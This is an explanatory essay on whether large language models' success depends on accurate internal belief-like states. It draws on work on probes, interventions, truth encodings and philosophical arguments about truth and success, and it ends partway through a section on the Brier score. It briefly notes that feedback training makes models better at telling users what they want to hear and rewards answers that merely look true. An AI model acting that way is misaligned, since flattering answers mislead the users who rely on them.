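# Does the success of large language models require accurate internal beliefs?

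## What is being explained, and what would count as an internal belief

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of internal numbers that determine a model's output, and people find it very hard to work out what those numbers do. So when a model names the right capital city or writes a program that runs, its makers can confirm that the output is good without knowing why the model produced it.

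One explanation for the success of large language models is that they have something like true beliefs. On this view, a model has internal states that represent the world, these states are mostly accurate, and their accuracy makes the output good. How much this explains, and how anyone could check it, depends on what is meant by "success", "represent" and above all "belief", which people use loosely.

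### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

Take the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A good model continues with "Austin".

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the pieces need not be meaningful. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The software then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text.

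These vectors pass through a stack of layers (Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 30b has 60). In each layer, an operation called "attention" moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into those of later ones, so the vector at "is" can receive information from "Dallas" and "capital". A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The prediction depends only on that vector, so any information used to predict the next word has to reach it, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. To write more than one token, the software picks a likely one, appends it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

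A language model's parameters are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Its activations, which are the values in its vectors, differ for each prompt. An "internal state" is a pattern of activations.

### What training rewards

Training sets the model's parameters, starting with a stage based on prediction. The procedure gives the model the opening of a passage, compares its probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. If that token is "Austin" and the model gave it 0.9, the error is about 0.11. At 0.5 the error is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large errors. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to Millière and Buckner.

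Developers then train the model to give good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind that got high ratings. A second model, trained to predict people's ratings, usually rates some of the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein say this training makes models more conversational and better at telling users what they want to hear. Developers also reward models for solving tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

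No phase of training compares the model's internal states with the world. Prediction training rewards matching the text, even when the text is wrong. Raters reward answers they like, and a checker rewards the right result however the model reached it. If a model does have accurate internal states about Texas, they arose because they helped it predict text, please raters or produce results that pass the check.

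### Success at what?

The training phases correspond roughly to different things that people call success, and these can come apart.

Predicting text well is different from getting facts right. In the transcript of a failed geography quiz, the word after "the capital of Texas is" may well be "Houston", so a good predictor gives "Houston" substantial probability.

One kind of success is answering questions correctly. Millière and Buckner cite results that put GPT-4, a 2023 model long since replaced by newer ones, between the 80th and 99th percentiles on graduate admissions tests such as the GRE and LSAT. They warn that such scores mean less if the test questions were in the training text. More recent work uses problems with less of an answer key. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding which patients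 to test for chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 different outputs for each case and mainly measured how coherent those outputs were with one another, rather than how often they were right.

Another kind of success is acting well over many steps. Suppose a model has to plan a visit to the Texas state capitol, book the travel, and rearrange the trip when the flight lands in Houston instead of Austin. If each step in a task has a 99% chance of going right, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, the model will complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time. A model that does better must make very few errors or correct them as it goes.

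An explanation of one of these may not fit the others. A memorised sentence about Austin is enough to answer the question, but it doesn't help much with the missed connection.

### When an internal state represents something

Good performance does not by itself show how a system achieves it. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this in 1981 with an imaginary machine, now usually called Blockhead. It converses as well as an adult human because its builders have stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might say to it. It answers the Dallas question correctly by retrieving a stored reply, although nothing in it stands for Texas.

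So what would it take for something in a language model to stand for Texas? Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate vector a "representation", which makes the answer trivially yes. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes something more demanding. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, relative to some task, if it meets these conditions:

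- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers them as building blocks that many theories of representation share, and she does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

Suppose *Z* is a property, such as which state the city in the prompt lies in, and *h* is the activations at some point in the model. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is *I*(*Z*;*h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*), where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and *H*(*Z*|*h*) is the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. If the prompts mention cities from four states equally often, *H*(*Z*) is 2 bits. Activations that identify the state carry 2 bits, and activations that only narrow it down to two equally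 likely states carry 1 bit. This quantity is defined over the whole range of prompts, because a single activation vector does not vary and so cannot be informative in this sense.

Many things carry information, though. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. The use condition excludes information that a system carries but doesn't use. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with an uncle whose stock tips are reliably wrong. His nephew forecasts prices very well by reversing every tip. The forecasts come entirely from what the uncle said, but they are not the uncle's view of the market, because he buys shares based on his own bad predictions.

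The last condition is that a state can be mistaken. Harding counts a state as incorrect if it leads later parts of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Suppose the model has a state for "Oklahoma" when it processes "Dallas", and then answers "Oklahoma City". The incorrect state explains the wrong answer, since the later layers processed that state correctly.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops the condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong, because correct representation and success do not always go together. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on them, while a flawless map reliably misleads someone who always holds it the wrong way round. Yetman instead requires that the state help cause behaviour that holds up when conditions change slightly. This is a good objection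 to the view that accurate states explain success regardless of how the system uses them. But asking whether a model's states are accurate only makes sense if they could be inaccurate, so a definition used for that question has to keep the possibility of misrepresentation.

### What a belief adds

A belief-like state is one that represents a claim as true, or as likely to some degree, and helps determine the model's output. A state that represents only Texas is not yet a belief, because "Texas" can't be true or false the way "Dallas is in Texas" can.

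Levinstein and Herrmann base their account of belief on Harding's conditions, applied to the property of truth. The activations must carry information about whether a claim is true, the model must use this information, and it must be possible for the activations to represent a false claim as true. In a later paper, they describe an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses when it computes what to say.

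This demand is stronger than it may look, because a model could link Dallas to Texas while answering the question and still have no general-purpose mark that separates true sentences from false ones. Making the link amounts to treating one particular claim as true, so evidence of it does not show that the model has such a mark. Neither the link nor the mark would settle whether the model's internal states are about Texas itself or only about how people write about Texas, which Yetman deliberately leaves open.

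A model's output probabilities are not a direct measure of its degree of belief. If "Austin" gets 0.6 after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", some of the remaining 0.4 may be on "the" or "called", which can begin continuations that name Austin a few words later. And in the failed quiz, a high probability for "Houston" reflects the pupil's mistake, so the model need not have a false belief about Texas.

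### Looking inside and changing what is there

If belief-like states are patterns of activations, researchers need a way to find them. The most common tool is the probe, a small separate classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property. To build one for truth, researchers write a large set of true and false statements, run each through the model, and record the activation vector at the last token from a fairly late layer. They use the last token because information only moves forward through the text, so only that token's vector can reflect the whole statement. They then train the probe on the correct labels to predict whether each statement is true from its vector, without giving it the text. They judge the probe by its accuracy on statements that were not in its training set.

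A probe that does well there shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it.

To test whether a model uses information, researchers change the activations in the middle of the computation and look at what happens to the output. In Harding's version, they reduce the information about one property while leaving the vector otherwise unchanged. If the model then does worse at the task, it was using that information. This is hard because one vector carries information about many properties, and an edit that removes the information about which state Dallas is in may also damage the information that Dallas is a city. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the vector either, so Harding requires the information to drop for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

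Interventions can also replace one content with another, which gives a sharper test because it predicts a particular new output. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes work of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the words "the opposite of small is" and replaced its internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym". Its answer changed from "large" to "little". They also traced the Dallas prompt and found that the model first arrived at Texas internally, then combined Texas with something like "say a capital" to reach Austin. If the model uses its internal state for Texas in the way it appears to, replacing that state with the one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento".

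### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Language models succeed because they have accurate beliefs" could mean that success logically requires accurate beliefs. Without restrictions, that claim is false. As Yetman notes, a look-up table can reproduce any finite pairing of inputs and outputs that a system with representations can produce. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of logical necessity, even though such a table might be absurdly large and we can't infer from its possibility how real models work. Levinstein and Herrmann take seriously the possibility that models have beliefs, but they also deny that models must have them. Narrower claims, about particular families of tasks and particular internal structures, could still be true, and would have to be settled by mathematical proof.

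The claim could instead mean that accurate beliefs are the best explanation of models' actual success. The success argument is the inference, on these grounds, from competence to accurate belief-like states. Herrmann and Levinstein use the term "standard explanation" for a closely related view, that models do well partly because they represent features of the world and use those representations to decide what text to output. Read this way, the claim has to be weighed against other explanations, and it can hold for some tasks and fail for others. For example, it might be right about capital cities but wrong about long multiplication.

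Or it could mean only that describing a model as having beliefs is useful. Smolin and Wilder test this. They infer a single number from some of a model's outputs on a case, interpret it as a degree of belief, and use it to predict the other outputs. For the most capable models, the predictions order these outputs correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is good evidence that the outputs are consistent, but consistent outputs can be wrong. A model that always acted as though Houston were the capital of Texas, in its answers, bets and travel plans, would be just as easy to predict as one that had the capital right.

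The difference between the last two claims depends on what a belief is. On some theories, a belief is an inner state that plays the right role. On others, known as interpretationism, a system has beliefs if its actions are predictable enough on the assumption that it is rational and has them. If interpretationism is right, Smolin and Wilder's results come close to showing that the models have beliefs, even if researchers never find one with a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the models mostly for practical reasons. A language model's behaviour is almost entirely text, and the model has no obvious stake in the bets economists use to measure human beliefs, but researchers can read and alter every number in it.

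## The argument from success to accurate beliefs

The success argument starts from the fact that language models do well and works back to what must be going on inside them. Most of its steps appear in two papers by the same pair of philosophers, the one on lie detection by Levinstein and Herrmann and the later one on standards for belief by Herrmann and Levinstein. Written out in full, it goes like this:

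1. Language models reliably do well at predicting text and, after further training, at giving answers that people want.
2. They do well partly because they represent features of the world and use those representations to choose their output.
3. In many settings, a system does better at its task if it keeps track of which claims are true.
4. So models may well have belief-like states that track the truth.
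5. Accurate belief-like states explain the models' success better than any rival explanation does.
6. So models probably have accurate belief-like states.

To support the second step, Herrmann and Levinstein cite strong evidence that models represent colours and spatial directions. If a model represents direction because doing so is useful, it might represent whether a sentence is true for the same reason. They call this a "live hypothesis" and stop at step 4. The last two steps turn a reason to look for accurate beliefs into a reason to think that models have them. This requires a comparison with rival explanations, which the first four steps don't include.

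Levinstein and Herrmann defend the third step with decision theory, which describes an ideal chooser who combines degrees of belief with desires. Let *P*(*s*) be the chooser's probability that the world is in state *s*, and let *U*(*a*,*s*) be how much she values the result of doing *a* in that state. She picks the act with the highest expected utility, EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*)*U*(*a*,*s*), summed over all states.

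Suppose an investor can buy a share that will either gain 20% or lose 10%. If the true chance of a gain is 0.2, buying loses 4% on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4). An investor who thinks the chance is 0.6 expects to make 8%, so she buys. Even if she cares only about money and not about accuracy, her inaccurate belief leads her to make a purchase that loses money on average.

Levinstein and Herrmann add that evolution can favour accurate beliefs for a similar reason, quoting the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. But they also cite models of evolution and learning in which accurate beliefs, or beliefs of any kind, bring no advantage. The third step is therefore limited to "many settings".

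### The objection that models only predict words

Some people reject the argument before it compares explanations. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language based on how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning and without any model of the world. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes a related case about the "bare-bones" model, the program that computes next-word probabilities, without the chat software around it.

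Suppose someone asks such a model to continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Shanahan argues that they are really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. The same is true of "Twinkle twinkle", whose continuation isn't a claim about the world. He therefore distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. He accepts that a model stores knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does, and an encyclopedia doesn't literally know anything. He concludes that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the words it predicts.

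Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor whose only goal is to maximise her profit still uses beliefs about companies to make it. Similarly, a model whose only task is to predict words might do it by distinguishing true claims from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about evolution. It selects for passing on genes, not for truth, but humans still track the truth in some domains as a by-product.

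The reply correctly rejects the inference that a model has no beliefs because it only predicts words. Predicting words is a task, and describing a task doesn't rule out using beliefs to do it. But the reply doesn't show that models have beliefs. The investor example can't show this either, because everyone already agreed that investors have beliefs.

The comparison with evolution also has a weakness. A prehistoric human who misjudged the depth of a river could drown no matter what everyone else believed about the river, but prediction training penalises a mistake only when it conflicts with the training text.

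Shanahan also argues that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its owner can update it in the light of evidence from that world, and that a bare-bones model has no access to anything outside its text. The goal-and-means reply doesn't address this argument. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he never meant to say that models are "just" predictors in some deep metaphysical sense, but was discussing when the word "belief" is appropriate. He says the word originally applies to situations in which someone goes to look at a pot, finds out whether it is full of water, and acts differently as a result. A simple chatbot can't do this, but systems that take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot come progressively closer, and he thinks the word needs fewer caveats as they do.

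This is a sensible view about the word "belief", though it has less force now that many systems search the web and run code. It also does little to weaken the success argument, which needs only belief-like states and not beliefs in this fuller sense. However, Levinstein and Herrmann admit that they haven't fully answered the worry about world models. Even if a model tracks something like truth because this helps it predict, a sceptic can say that the state it uses isn't the sort of thing that could be true or false about the world.

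Calling a model a next-word predictor also explains little about it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine one system that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that can't explain why only the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. They also argue that later training changes what a model is for. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer began adjusting it for children. On this view, developers who adjust a predictor until it gives good advice have likewise made an advice-giver.

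Shanahan had already denied that such training changes much, arguing that the result is still a model of how text continues, slightly skewed towards continuations that raters approve of. Even if Grzankowski and colleagues are right about this, it doesn't follow that the models have beliefs. They add to prediction a learned network of associations among tokens, and a model trained on people's ratings of its advice might track what people like to hear.

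### When predicting text rewards knowing the truth

Whether prediction training rewards a model for tracking the truth depends on the text. Suppose, for illustration, that the name is "Canberra" in 70% of the texts that name Australia's capital and "Sydney" in the other 30%, and that a model has to predict which name comes next. The loss for each prediction is again −ln *p*, measured in nats.

Suppose 70% of texts correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital and 30% name Sydney. A model that always gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats. A model that always gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01, or about 1.39 nats, because it does slightly better on the texts that name Canberra but much worse on those that name Sydney. No fixed prediction has a lower average loss than 0.7 and 0.3,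 so if the model has no other information about which city a text will name, training pushes it towards these frequencies and away from confidence in the truth.

Now suppose that the 70% come from informed writers and the 30% from uninformed ones, and that the rest of the text shows which kind of writer it is. A model can then assign a probability of 0.99 to Canberra for informed writers and 0.99 to Sydney for uninformed ones, which reduces its average loss to 0.01 nats. An imperfect cue also helps. If 90% of informed writers cite a source and only 10% of uninformed writers do, the best predictions have an average loss of about 0.29 nats, less than half the loss from matching the frequencies.

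| What the model does | Probability it gives "Canberra" | Average cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the overall frequencies | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Is always confident in the truth | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| Uses an imperfect cue to the writer | 0.95 with a source, 0.21 without | 0.29 |
| Uses a perfect cue to the writer | 0.99 for informed writers, 0.01 for others | 0.01 |

To get these savings, the model has to combine information about how well informed the writer is and which answer informed writers give.

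*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general result. Each passage contains two factual statements. With probability *ρ* both are correct, and otherwise the answers in both are random. A model that can infer from the first statement which kind of passage this is will predict the second one better. When there are very many possible answers, this lowers the average prediction loss by *H*₂(*ρ*) = −*ρ* ln *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *ρ*). At *ρ* = 0.7 the reduction is 0.61 nats, the same as the maximum reduction from a perfect cue in the Canberra case. The reduction is largest, at 0.69 nats, when half the passages are correct.

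They also trained a tiny one-layer model on passages like these, 99% of them correct. The model memorised the right answers within the first 1,000 training batches and gave them confidently even after a false first statement. After about 7,500 batches, a probe could suddenly distinguish true first statements from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the right answer when the first statement was false. So training on prediction alone can produce something like an internal marker for truth, at least when true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements.

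Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether false statements cluster in ordinary text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled about 2% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report about a cancelled concert can therefore contain a "false" event, and the clustering may have nothing to do with misinformed writers.

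Their test of Meta's Llama 3 8B is more relevant because that model learned from ordinary text. When two false sentences about people's languages came before the test sentence, the model assigned the correct answer only about a quarter of the probability it assigned after two true ones. One would expect this from a model that uses earlier statements to estimate how reliable the text is.

### Truth, or what informed people write?

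In the Canberra case, the successful model could store that Canberra is the capital and that informed writers say what is true. It could instead store that informed writers say "Canberra" and other writers say "Sydney". Both versions give exactly the same predictions, so we can't determine from the average loss which one the model has.

Predicting what informed writers will say differs from having accurate beliefs when those writers are wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid, until researchers in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most of them. For a model that learns only from medical texts of the 1960s, the best prediction after "the usual cause of stomach ulcers is" would be the doctors' mistaken answer. A belief-like state with the right answer would make the model's predictions worse, unless the model also represented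 the fact that the doctors didn't have that answer. Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments don't separate accurate beliefs from accurate predictions of text, because in their setup the "true" answer is the one that appears most often for that subject.

Language models often have to continue sentences that nobody has written before, which is a reason to think they store facts and not just what people have said. Suppose no training text says whether Melbourne is closer to Australia's capital or to Sydney. A list of informed people's past statements wouldn't contain the answer, but a model that had stored the cities' locations could compute it. This is a reason to expect some internal structure that mirrors the world. But the argument applies to questions whose answers follow from other things the model has learned, and if those things are mistakes that many people share, the model's answer can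 be wrong too.

Perhaps prediction training favours truth even when the text gives no clue about its writer, because true answers fit together better than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something close to this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give 50% of the probability to the correct solution and 50% in total to the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got about 49%, which is no advantage. The contrast held in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

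Correct answers seem to have an advantage over random errors because random errors are unpredictable. Krestnikov had earlier proposed that models favour whichever set of answers has the shortest description, but withdrew the claim after better controls failed to support it. Unlike the other false rules, one that changed only the first multiplication in a problem lost out to the correct answers, which got about 56%, and nobody knows why. The models were small and trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

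Still, the result counts against the idea that prediction training inherently favors the truth. "Sydney" is a consistent error, like most popular misconceptions. Frequency also mattered a lot. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models rated the false solution as more likely than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, that figure rose to 90%. If the third step of the success argument holds for text prediction, it holds because of particular features of the text, such as scattered errors and clues about who is well informed.

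### Would success without accurate beliefs be a miracle?

Even if tracking the truth would help models succeed, they might not do it. To conclude that they do, the full success argument uses inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than the alternatives.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines this inference for credences, or degrees of belief. In its example, a model navigates a simulated environment with text commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout in detail. One might conclude that the model must have internal degrees of confidence about where things are, since nothing else would explain how it does this.

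They compare this to the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which they credit to Hilary Putnam. Realists hold that our best scientific theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. According to *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, the argument is that realism best explains the success of science, which would otherwise be miraculous. The version for language models replaces unobservable things such as electrons with internal credences.

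Keeling and Street call the argument "too quick". Credences could explain the model's spatial abilities, but the model may instead have learned statistical patterns in language that are good enough for predicting the next word on spatial tasks. They accept that probes can tell true statements from false ones better than chance, but note that this would also be possible if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims. A state could also mark claims as true or false without coming in degrees, which would make it belief-like but not a credence. They conclude that credences in language models are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive.

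The general complaint seems right, even though the desire example is far-fetched. Suppose that accurate internal states would produce a certain test score 90% of the time, and that learned word patterns would produce it 60% of the time. Seeing the score then multiplies the odds in favour of accurate states by only 1.5. If word patterns would produce the score just 1% of the time, the multiplier is 90. The strength of the argument from success therefore depends on the task, and can't be judged from a general claim that models are impressive. Finding the way through a layout that no text describes should be much stronger evidence than answering a question whose answer appears on thousands of websites.

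The argument is also harder to make for language models than for scientific theories. Scientific theories are written down, so we can read what they claim before asking whether their success shows that the claims are true. With a language model, it is still in question whether there are any claims to assess. Good performance has to serve as evidence both that the model has belief-like states and that these states are accurate.

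Another reply to the no-miracles argument carries over fairly well to language models. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen said that the success of science is no surprise, because scientists throw away the theories that fail. Training similarly adjusts a model's parameters until its predictions are good, and developers wouldn't have released the model if training hadn't worked. The standard objection is that this explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. Similarly, training explains why a model's parameters fit the training text, but to understand why they also work on new problems, we have to know what training put into them.

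On this point, though, researchers who study language models are much better off than philosophers of science, because they can look inside the model rather than only infer from its success that its beliefs are accurate.

### Does truth itself explain anything?

A more abstract objection to the fifth step is that accuracy cannot explain success at all. It comes from deflationism, the view that there is no more to a claim's being true than the claim itself. Its central idea is the equivalence schema: the claim that *p* is true if and only if *p*. For example, the claim that Austin is the capital of Texas is true if and only if Austin is the capital of Texas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, the philosopher Paul Horwich takes such instances to be "conceptually basic and explanatorily fundamental", so in his view they don't rest on a deeper property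 that all true claims share.

Suppose a model plans a trip to the Texas state capitol, and the visitor gets there. One might explain this by saying that the model's belief about the capital was true. A deflationist can explain it without the word "true". The model represented Austin as the capital, it used this representation to choose the destination, and Austin is the capital. Explanations of other successes would involve other facts. For the deflationist, "Models succeed because their beliefs are true" is a convenient summary of thousands of these explanations.

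One reply is that this style of explanation works equally well for lucky successes. A model might represent a museum as opening at 9 when it really opens at 10, and schedule a visit for 11. The visit succeeds, and we can explain why by listing what the model represented, what it scheduled and when the museum opened, but nothing in that list identifies the success as lucky. A plan to arrive at 9:30 would have failed, while any visit planned around the correct opening time would have succeeded. The reliable success seems to differ from the lucky one exactly in that the model's representation of the opening time was true.

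Another reply concerns systematic success, which *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* distinguishes from a single success. The paper discusses the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that deflationists cannot explain systematic success. Kitcher holds that such success makes sense only if truth is a correspondence between representations and things, which depends on causal connections between them. The paper rejects this argument. It argues that the causal connections between a word and its object don't explain why actions succeed, in any of the usual senses of "explain", and it expresses doubt that truth has causal powers.

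Philosophers haven't settled this, but the argument from success doesn't depend on the answer. Even on the deflationist's account, the successful trip depended on the model having an internal state about Austin, on its using that state, and on Austin being the capital. Researchers would have to look for the same states whichever side is right. But deflationism does rule out treating accuracy as a single extra property that some models have more of and that makes them succeed.

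Deflationists also say that we need the word "true" to generalise over claims we can't list, as in "everything in that encyclopedia is true". This fits the Canberra case, since a model that has to predict thousands of writers on thousands of subjects could use a similar device. If it can register that a writer tends to be right, it can apply this to rivers, chemical elements and capital cities without learning the writer's accuracy on each subject separately. An internal marker for truth could therefore be useful even if truth has no deep nature.

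### An empirical question

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". Some tasks put little or no pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, and some may even favour systems without beliefs, but in many others an accurate map of the world is very useful. We can't work out which description fits a particular model by reflecting on what training rewards.

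They propose some ways to find out. One is to vary the pressure on a model to track truth, for instance by asking it to think hard about whether a sentence is true, and then check whether any internal representation of truth becomes easier to find. Another is to use claims with known probabilities. If a prompt says that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones, the model should be 40% confident that a randomly drawn ball is purple, and researchers can compare its internal state with that number.

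The broadest proposal is to identify the latent variables a model uses, meaning things that do not appear in its input but help it predict what comes next. For example, someone predicting a series of coin tosses may estimate the coin's bias, which they can't observe directly. In the Canberra case, the latent variable might be which city is the capital, how reliable the writer is, or which sort of website the text resembles. Any of these could lower the model's prediction error, but only the first would be about Australia.

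## What accuracy has to mean for the explanation to work

Suppose researchers find a state in a language model that seems to mark claims as true or false. For its accuracy to help explain the model's success, the marks have to be right often enough, and about the right things. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion, researchers choose a set of claims, decode how the state marks each one, and compare the marks with the facts. If the marks are simply true or false, many of the claims marked true should be true. If they are degrees of belief, they should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, a measure of error that gives forecasters no reason to overstate or understate their confidence.

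The internal state only has to be accurate on claims that the model ought to get right, given its training. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out what a speaker of an unknown language means. The listener starts with what the speaker says about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and turns to monetary policy later. So the test set should include "Paris is in France" but not "humans have free will" or "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins". A model can pass this test and still be wrong about many claims outside it.

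### Truth or reasonableness?

A model can only go by its training text, so requiring true beliefs may seem unfair. Someone who had read only medical textbooks from the 1960s would be reasonable to blame stomach ulcers on stress. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that requiring only beliefs that fit the model's evidence might be more appealing philosophically, since developers control that evidence and could trick a model into having terrible beliefs.

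They prefer truth to reasonableness as the standard, partly because truth is easier to test. Anyone can check which country Paris is in, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. They also think truth does more to explain performance: "True beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success." But they allow that reasonableness may be the more useful standard for models trained on specially curated or artificial text.

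Success at tasks that involve acting on the world seems to require true beliefs, not just reasonable ones. A patient whose ulcer is caused by bacteria will not recover by relaxing, even if the advice to relax was reasonable. The requirement is less clear for predicting text, where sharing the doctors' mistake can help a model predict what they wrote. Truth alone also gives us no reason to expect further success, since the model may have made a lucky guess. If it reached the true belief from good evidence, we can expect it to do well on the next question of the same kind.

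The accuracy criterion is closely related to the principle of charity from the philosophy of interpretation. Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of someone's beliefs unless we assume that most of them are true. In David Lewis's version, we should also attribute to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. Lewis would therefore attribute the mistake about ulcers to the reader of old textbooks, so his version is closer to the reasonableness standard that Herrmann and Levinstein reject.

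They add three more criteria. Coherence requires the verdicts to fit together, so that rewording a claim doesn't change its verdict and the same method works for compound claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires one way of decoding the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output, as one relies on a belief. States can meet all four criteria to different degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

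### Accurate about what?

In the Canberra example, a state that tracked Australia's capital led to the same predictions as a state that tracked what informed writers say about it. Herrmann and Levinstein list other properties that are easy to confuse with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. Their own criterion makes the confusion hard to avoid, because a claim is suitable for the test set if its truth is well settled, and experts tend to accept such claims and many websites tend to repeat them.

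Researchers can partly separate these properties by including popular mistakes and little-known truths in a test. Separating truth from expert opinion is harder, because the people who write the test also rely on experts, but it is possible where experts have since changed their minds. For example, if a model had read only medical texts from before the 1980s, a researcher could check what its internal states imply about ulcers, using knowledge that is missing from those texts.

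A model's internal state might instead track what is true within a story. If a user asks for the next chapter of a story in which the Moon is made of cheese, a good model has to keep track of that. A state that marks "the Moon is made of rock" as false is then accurate about the story but not about the actual Moon. A model may also need to track what its user thinks, just as a tutor has to notice that a pupil thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia in order to correct the mistake. Researchers can tell these states apart by keeping the claim the same and changing the story or the user. A state that tracks the actual world should stay the same.

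All of these states could be accurate and useful, but they explain different successes. Accuracy about the story explains good fiction, and accuracy about the user's opinions could explain why the user likes the answer, but neither would get a traveller to the right airport. To explain a particular success, we therefore have to specify what the model's internal states are accurate about.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a belief is defective if it is false, and that this is part of what makes it a belief. Someone who isn't a head chef makes a mistake by believing they are one, but not by imagining it. A language model trained only to predict text has internal states whose job is to help match the training data. If a simple but false model of the world were the most efficient way to do this, it would be doing its job perfectly well.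 Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a system arguably has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. They think later training can change this, because people can reward a model for truthful answers and so give its internal states a new standard to meet.

But the success argument doesn't depend on falsehood being a defect. A state can be accurate, and its accuracy can make the output good, even if the state's only function is to help predict text. Their more worrying claim is that a false model of the world might do just as well. Training for truthfulness doesn't fully rule this out, since raters can only reward what looks true to them.

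### How accurate?

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for degrees of belief. Let *p* be the probability that a state gives a claim, and let *o* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score for that claim is (*p* − *o*)², and the score for a set of claims is the average of their scores. A perfect score is 0, and a state that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 gets 0.25.

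The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who is 70% confident that it will rain and reports a probability of *x* has an expected score of 0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*², which equals (*x* − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest when she reports 0.7. If the measure were the distance between *x* and the outcome, her expected error would be 0.7 − 0.4*x*, and she would do best by claiming to be certain of rain.

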